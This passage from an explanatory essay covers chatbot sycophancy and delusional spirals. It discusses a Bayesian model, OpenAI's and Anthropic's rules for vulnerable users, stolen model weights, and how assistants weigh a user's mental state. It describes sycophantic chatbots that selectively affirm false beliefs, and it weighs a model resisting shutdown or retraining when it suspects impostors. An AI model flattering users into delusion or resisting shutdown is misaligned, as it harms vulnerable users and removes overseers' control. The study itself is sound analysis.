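Each fact that favours the false claim multiplies her odds on it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each fact that favours the truth divides them by 1.5. She is therefore 99% sure of the false claim once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of π.

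At first the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. If it is, her calculated chance of spiraling is below 0.8%. The chance rises with π, the rate at which the chatbot is sycophantic, and is significantly higher even when π is only 0.1. If the chatbot is always sycophantic, half of all users end up convinced of the false claim, because users tend to end up believing whichever opinion they voice first. A chatbot that invents facts at random also misleads users, but less often at every level.

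The spiral comes from a feedback loop. If p is the user's confidence in the false claim, the chance that the next fact she hears will favour it is:

0.4 × (1 − π) + π × p

When π is 0.8, this is above one half whenever p is above 52.5%. A user who leans very slightly towards the false claim will hear more evidence for it than against it, lean further, and voice it more often. The chatbot can cause this just by supporting whatever she has just said, without any plan to persuade her.

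Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. One was to forbid the chatbot from inventing facts, which helps, but the chatbot can still choose which true fact to mention. When the user voices the false claim, at least one of the two facts will support it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and a sycophantic chatbot will report that one. With π at 0.8, the tipping point rises from 52.5% to about 76%, so a user who has become fairly sure of something false can still spiral even when the chatbot reports only true facts.

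The other remedy was to warn the user. She knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but had to work out how sycophantic this one was as they talked. Spirals became much rarer, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels, she noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the replies. A chatbot limited to true facts misled this user more often than one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because careful selection is harder to detect than invention.

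### How far the model reaches

The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title covers two kinds of user. One reasons perfectly from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial, and all the large effects occur in her case. The other has been warned and has a correct model of the chatbot. A standard result in probability theory therefore caps her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the false claim at 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Her chance can be somewhat higher than the average at particular levels, which is where the simulations found an increase. The model thus gives strong support to the claim that sycophancy can mislead a trusting person who makes no errors of logic, but much weaker support to the claim that awareness is no protection.

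A warning may help real people less than the model implies. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. In interviews and surveys that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people grew sceptical when they noticed sycophancy, while others welcomed it.

The user in the model also has no source of information except the chatbot. If she hears one randomly chosen fact a day from somebody else, and π is 0.8, her tipping point rises from 52.5% to 65% when the chatbot can invent facts. When it can report only true ones, the tipping point disappears, because on average the evidence she hears supports the truth however deluded she already is. In this model, contact with other people and a truthful chatbot together protect her more than either does alone. Torres had cut ties with his family, and Alice's order to decline her sister's calls would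 also reduce her contact with other people, so it may deserve as much concern as her order to buy shares.

Chandra and colleagues chose plausible numbers rather than measuring them, although they cite an estimate that recent language models gave sycophantic replies 50% to 70% of the time. Their model covers only belief and leaves out lost sleep, drugs, illness and the many hours some users spend with a chatbot, so it can't be used to estimate how many real delusions sycophancy causes.

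### Company rules for vulnerable users

In October 2025 OpenAI made several goals more explicit in its Model Spec. As OpenAI summarises them, a model should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress, respond safely and with empathy to possible delusion or mania, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. The model replies that no aircraft can do that, and that he is clearly frightened and under stress. It suggests calming exercises and asks whether he would talk to a friend, a relative or a doctor. The reply rejects the belief but acknowledges the fear, and it keeps the conversation going. OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions.

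More than 170 clinicians helped with this work. They judged that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. In OpenAI's automated test, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% with the previous version of GPT-5 to 92% with the updated one. That increase probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI built its new tests around cases that existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Even the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

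Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its constitution warns against training Claude to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up. In unusual cases that advice isn't in the person's interest, and Claude might learn from the rule that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. The constitution favours firm rules where errors would be very harmful or where individual judgement may not be robust. These cases seem to include danger to life. TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness* quotes a rule that Claude should always refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

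| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A user is distressed but not in danger | Use judgement about what would help this person, with no automatic referral | Respond with empathy and support the user's real-world relationships |
| A user seems deluded | Care about the person's deep interests, without simply pleasing her | Don't affirm the belief; respond safely and with empathy |
| A life is at risk | Always refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information | Notice indirect signs as well as explicit ones; direct the user to help such as a crisis line |
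| A message claims authority it may not have | Be suspicious of unverified claims to speak for Anthropic | Give no authority by default to text in web pages, files or tool output |

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most over ordinary distress, and their approaches are similar when a life is in danger. OpenAI's detailed guides make a model's behaviour easier to test, for example by counting how often it affirms a delusion. Anthropic's approach can better accommodate someone who has already seen three therapists and wants to talk about something else, but it depends more on how the model interprets that person's state, which is hard to check.

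### Impostors and stolen models

It can also be difficult for a system to judge who is giving the orders. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it on their own computers and claim to be anyone. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on it, and says that this doesn't mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic. Under that wording, Claude need not cooperate with a thief or, presumably, with an employee who evades Anthropic's controls.

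However, a model can rarely verify who is typing. If it resisted shutdown whenever it suspected a thief, anyone who wanted an uncontrollable model would only have to persuade it that its real overseers were impostors. It has roughly three options:

| What the model does | If its real overseers are in charge | If a thief is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | Work continues | The thief has a capable accomplice |
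| Stops helping, but accepts shutdown and retraining | Work stops until the overseers sort out the mistake | The thief gains little at first, but could retrain the model |
| Resists shutdown and retraining | People lose control of a working model | The thief may lose control too, and nobody else gains it |

Stopping work seems the best of these options when the model can't tell which situation it is in, because if it stops by mistake, the real overseers lose some time but stay in control. A thief with the skill to retrain the model could eventually get around this, so only good security at the company can provide lasting protection.

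### Judging the principal

The same caution applies to Alice, but stopping work isn't always safe for her. Sharma and colleagues argue that when someone is in acute crisis, her immediate safety should take precedence over her empowerment, and that insisting on her autonomy could do harm if it delayed help. They also argue that each person has to discover her own values, and that an AI system that substitutes its judgement for hers risks disempowering her, even if it is meant to help.

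Both claims are plausible, and they conflict whenever it is unclear whether Alice is in crisis. If the assistant ignores her condition, it may help her lose her savings. If it acts on its own opinion of her condition, it gains a way to overrule her that she can't easily challenge, because an unwell person might also argue that she is well.

Even a good detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose 700 of every million users are showing signs of psychosis or mania, in line with OpenAI's estimate. A detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 people who were unwell and about 1,000 who weren't, so only 39% of its warnings would be right. OpenAI makes the same point about its own system, comparing the problem to screening for rare diseases.

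It helps to assess a person's capacity separately for each decision. Sharma and colleagues' vulnerability scale includes compromised *decision-making capacity*, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Someone can have it for one decision and lack it for another. Alice may be able to choose her breakfast on the same morning that she can't weigh the risk of losing her savings, so the assistant has no reason to question her about breakfast.

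Alice should still be able to switch the assistant off, because a faulty assistant could treat her alarm as a symptom and carry on. The assistant can accept shutdown even if it refuses to buy the shares.

In a delusional spiral, the assistant may also struggle to notice the user's delusion because it has been agreeing with the user for hours. A second model that hasn't taken part in the conversation might recognize the delusion more easily, unless it has the same blind spots. This is one argument for OpenAI's practice of moving sensitive conversations to a different model.

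### Responses short of taking over

The assistant can do many things between obeying Alice and overruling her. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, lists several ways for an assistant to respond, which include asking, monitoring, deferring, escalating to someone else and deliberately holding back. Their effects depend on what is actually wrong:

| Response to Alice's order | If she is well | If she is manic | If someone is coercing her |
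|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her to explain | A brief annoyance | She may give a confident and persuasive answer | She may be unable to answer freely |
| Wait a day before buying | She may miss a good price | She may sleep, or talk to somebody | She gains time, but the person may become angry |
| Refuse to invest everything, but offer to invest a small part | She has to place the full order herself | She keeps most of her savings | She keeps most of her savings, at some risk to herself |
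| Contact someone she chose earlier | Her privacy suffers for no benefit | Someone who knows her can judge | It helps, unless she chose the person who is now coercing her |

Asking the person takes little effort and should usually come first, but it works best when the problem is a misunderstanding. Delay suits temporary states. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls a pause that gives a person a chance to think a strategic point of friction, although it recommends such pauses for tired overseers rather than for people who are ill. Delay is a poor response to an emergency, such as when someone asks how to get out of a violent home tonight.

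A simple rule relates each response to the strength of the evidence. The assistant should step in when:

P(she is unwell) > harm if she is well / (harm if she is well + benefit if she is unwell)

Suppose that stepping in would be worth 100 points to Alice if she were manic. If she were well, waiting a day would do her 1 point of harm, and calling her sister about her mental health would do 200. The assistant should wait if the chance that she is manic is above about 1%, but should call only if it is above 67%. A warning from the detector described above would be right 39% of the time, so after a warning the assistant should wait and not call. The numbers are invented, and estimating the real ones involves value judgements about privacy and money, but the rule shows why weak evidence can justify a mild and reversible response but not a drastic one.

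Other people are often better placed than the assistant to judge Alice's situation, but involving them can be dangerous. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study described domestic violence, and some had no one to turn to. An assistant that contacted "a family member" by default might alert an abuser. Alice could reduce this risk by naming someone while she is well and stating when the assistant may contact that person. It would also help if she could change the name in private.

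### When nobody is there to ask

Arrangements of this kind also matter when Alice is unconscious, unreachable or dead. Ferreira's theoretical paper describes authority that lasts beyond one conversation. In it, a personal assistant acts under a *standing mandate*, an authorisation that defines what the assistant may do on someone's behalf and lasts until that person revokes it. The mandate is separate from ownership, which is the practical power to keep the system running or shut it down. A company can own an assistant while its customer holds the mandate.

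Separating the two clarifies some cases of absence. If Alice is on a plane, her mandate continues, and the assistant can pay a bill she has approved. In one of Ferreira's examples, an assistant receives a critical warning from its user's workplace and news that her child is on the way to hospital. It tells her about the child first, and the warning can wait or go to a colleague. The assistant doesn't need a new instruction to do this, and it avoids making her work decisions for her by passing the warning to someone with the authority to deal with it.

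If no one holds a valid mandate, the system's current owner is responsible for it, and should be identifiable and have a working way to shut it down. After Alice's death, for example, the company that owns her assistant couldn't excuse the assistant's actions by saying that nobody had told it to stop.

A long illness is harder because Ferreira's mandate protects Alice through her ability to revoke it, and she can't do that in a coma. The longer she can't revise her instructions, the less reason there is to assume they still express what she wants. It would be sensible to shrink the assistant's powers over time, from managing her affairs to paying her bills, unless somebody else has authority to renew them.

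Mania creates the opposite problem, because Alice can still revoke the mandate but may do so for reasons she would later reject. Suppose that while well, she told her assistant to delay any large transfer she requested after several nights without sleep. At three in the morning, she cancels that instruction. The rule suggested earlier for her instructions about food would also work here. It delays any cancellation by a day, whether or not the assistant thinks she is ill.

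### Measuring the principal's state

A reliable measure of Alice's condition would make all these decisions easier. Ferreira proposes that an assistant observe the world, its own condition and its principal's condition. The assistant can only estimate the last of these, so it should state how uncertain it is and let Alice correct the estimate. An assistant that tracked her sleep, movement and messages could notice changes she had missed. But it would need to collect very intimate data, which a coercive partner or an employer might demand to see.

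One informal proposal goes further and would measure an overseer's brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. It treats the overseer as a noisy channel and assumes that her control over a system gets worse as her attention becomes less steady:

quality of control ≈ 1 / (1 + α × H)

H is the variation in the overseer's attention over time, and α depends on the design of the interface. If α is 1, an overseer with an H of 1 would have half the control of a perfectly steady one. The idea is speculative, and no experiment has yet confirmed the formula or shown that brain recordings can measure the kind of clarity it needs. Steady attention is also different from sound judgement. Someone calmly convinced of a delusion could score well, while a frightened person who had correctly noticed the system malfunctioning could score badly.
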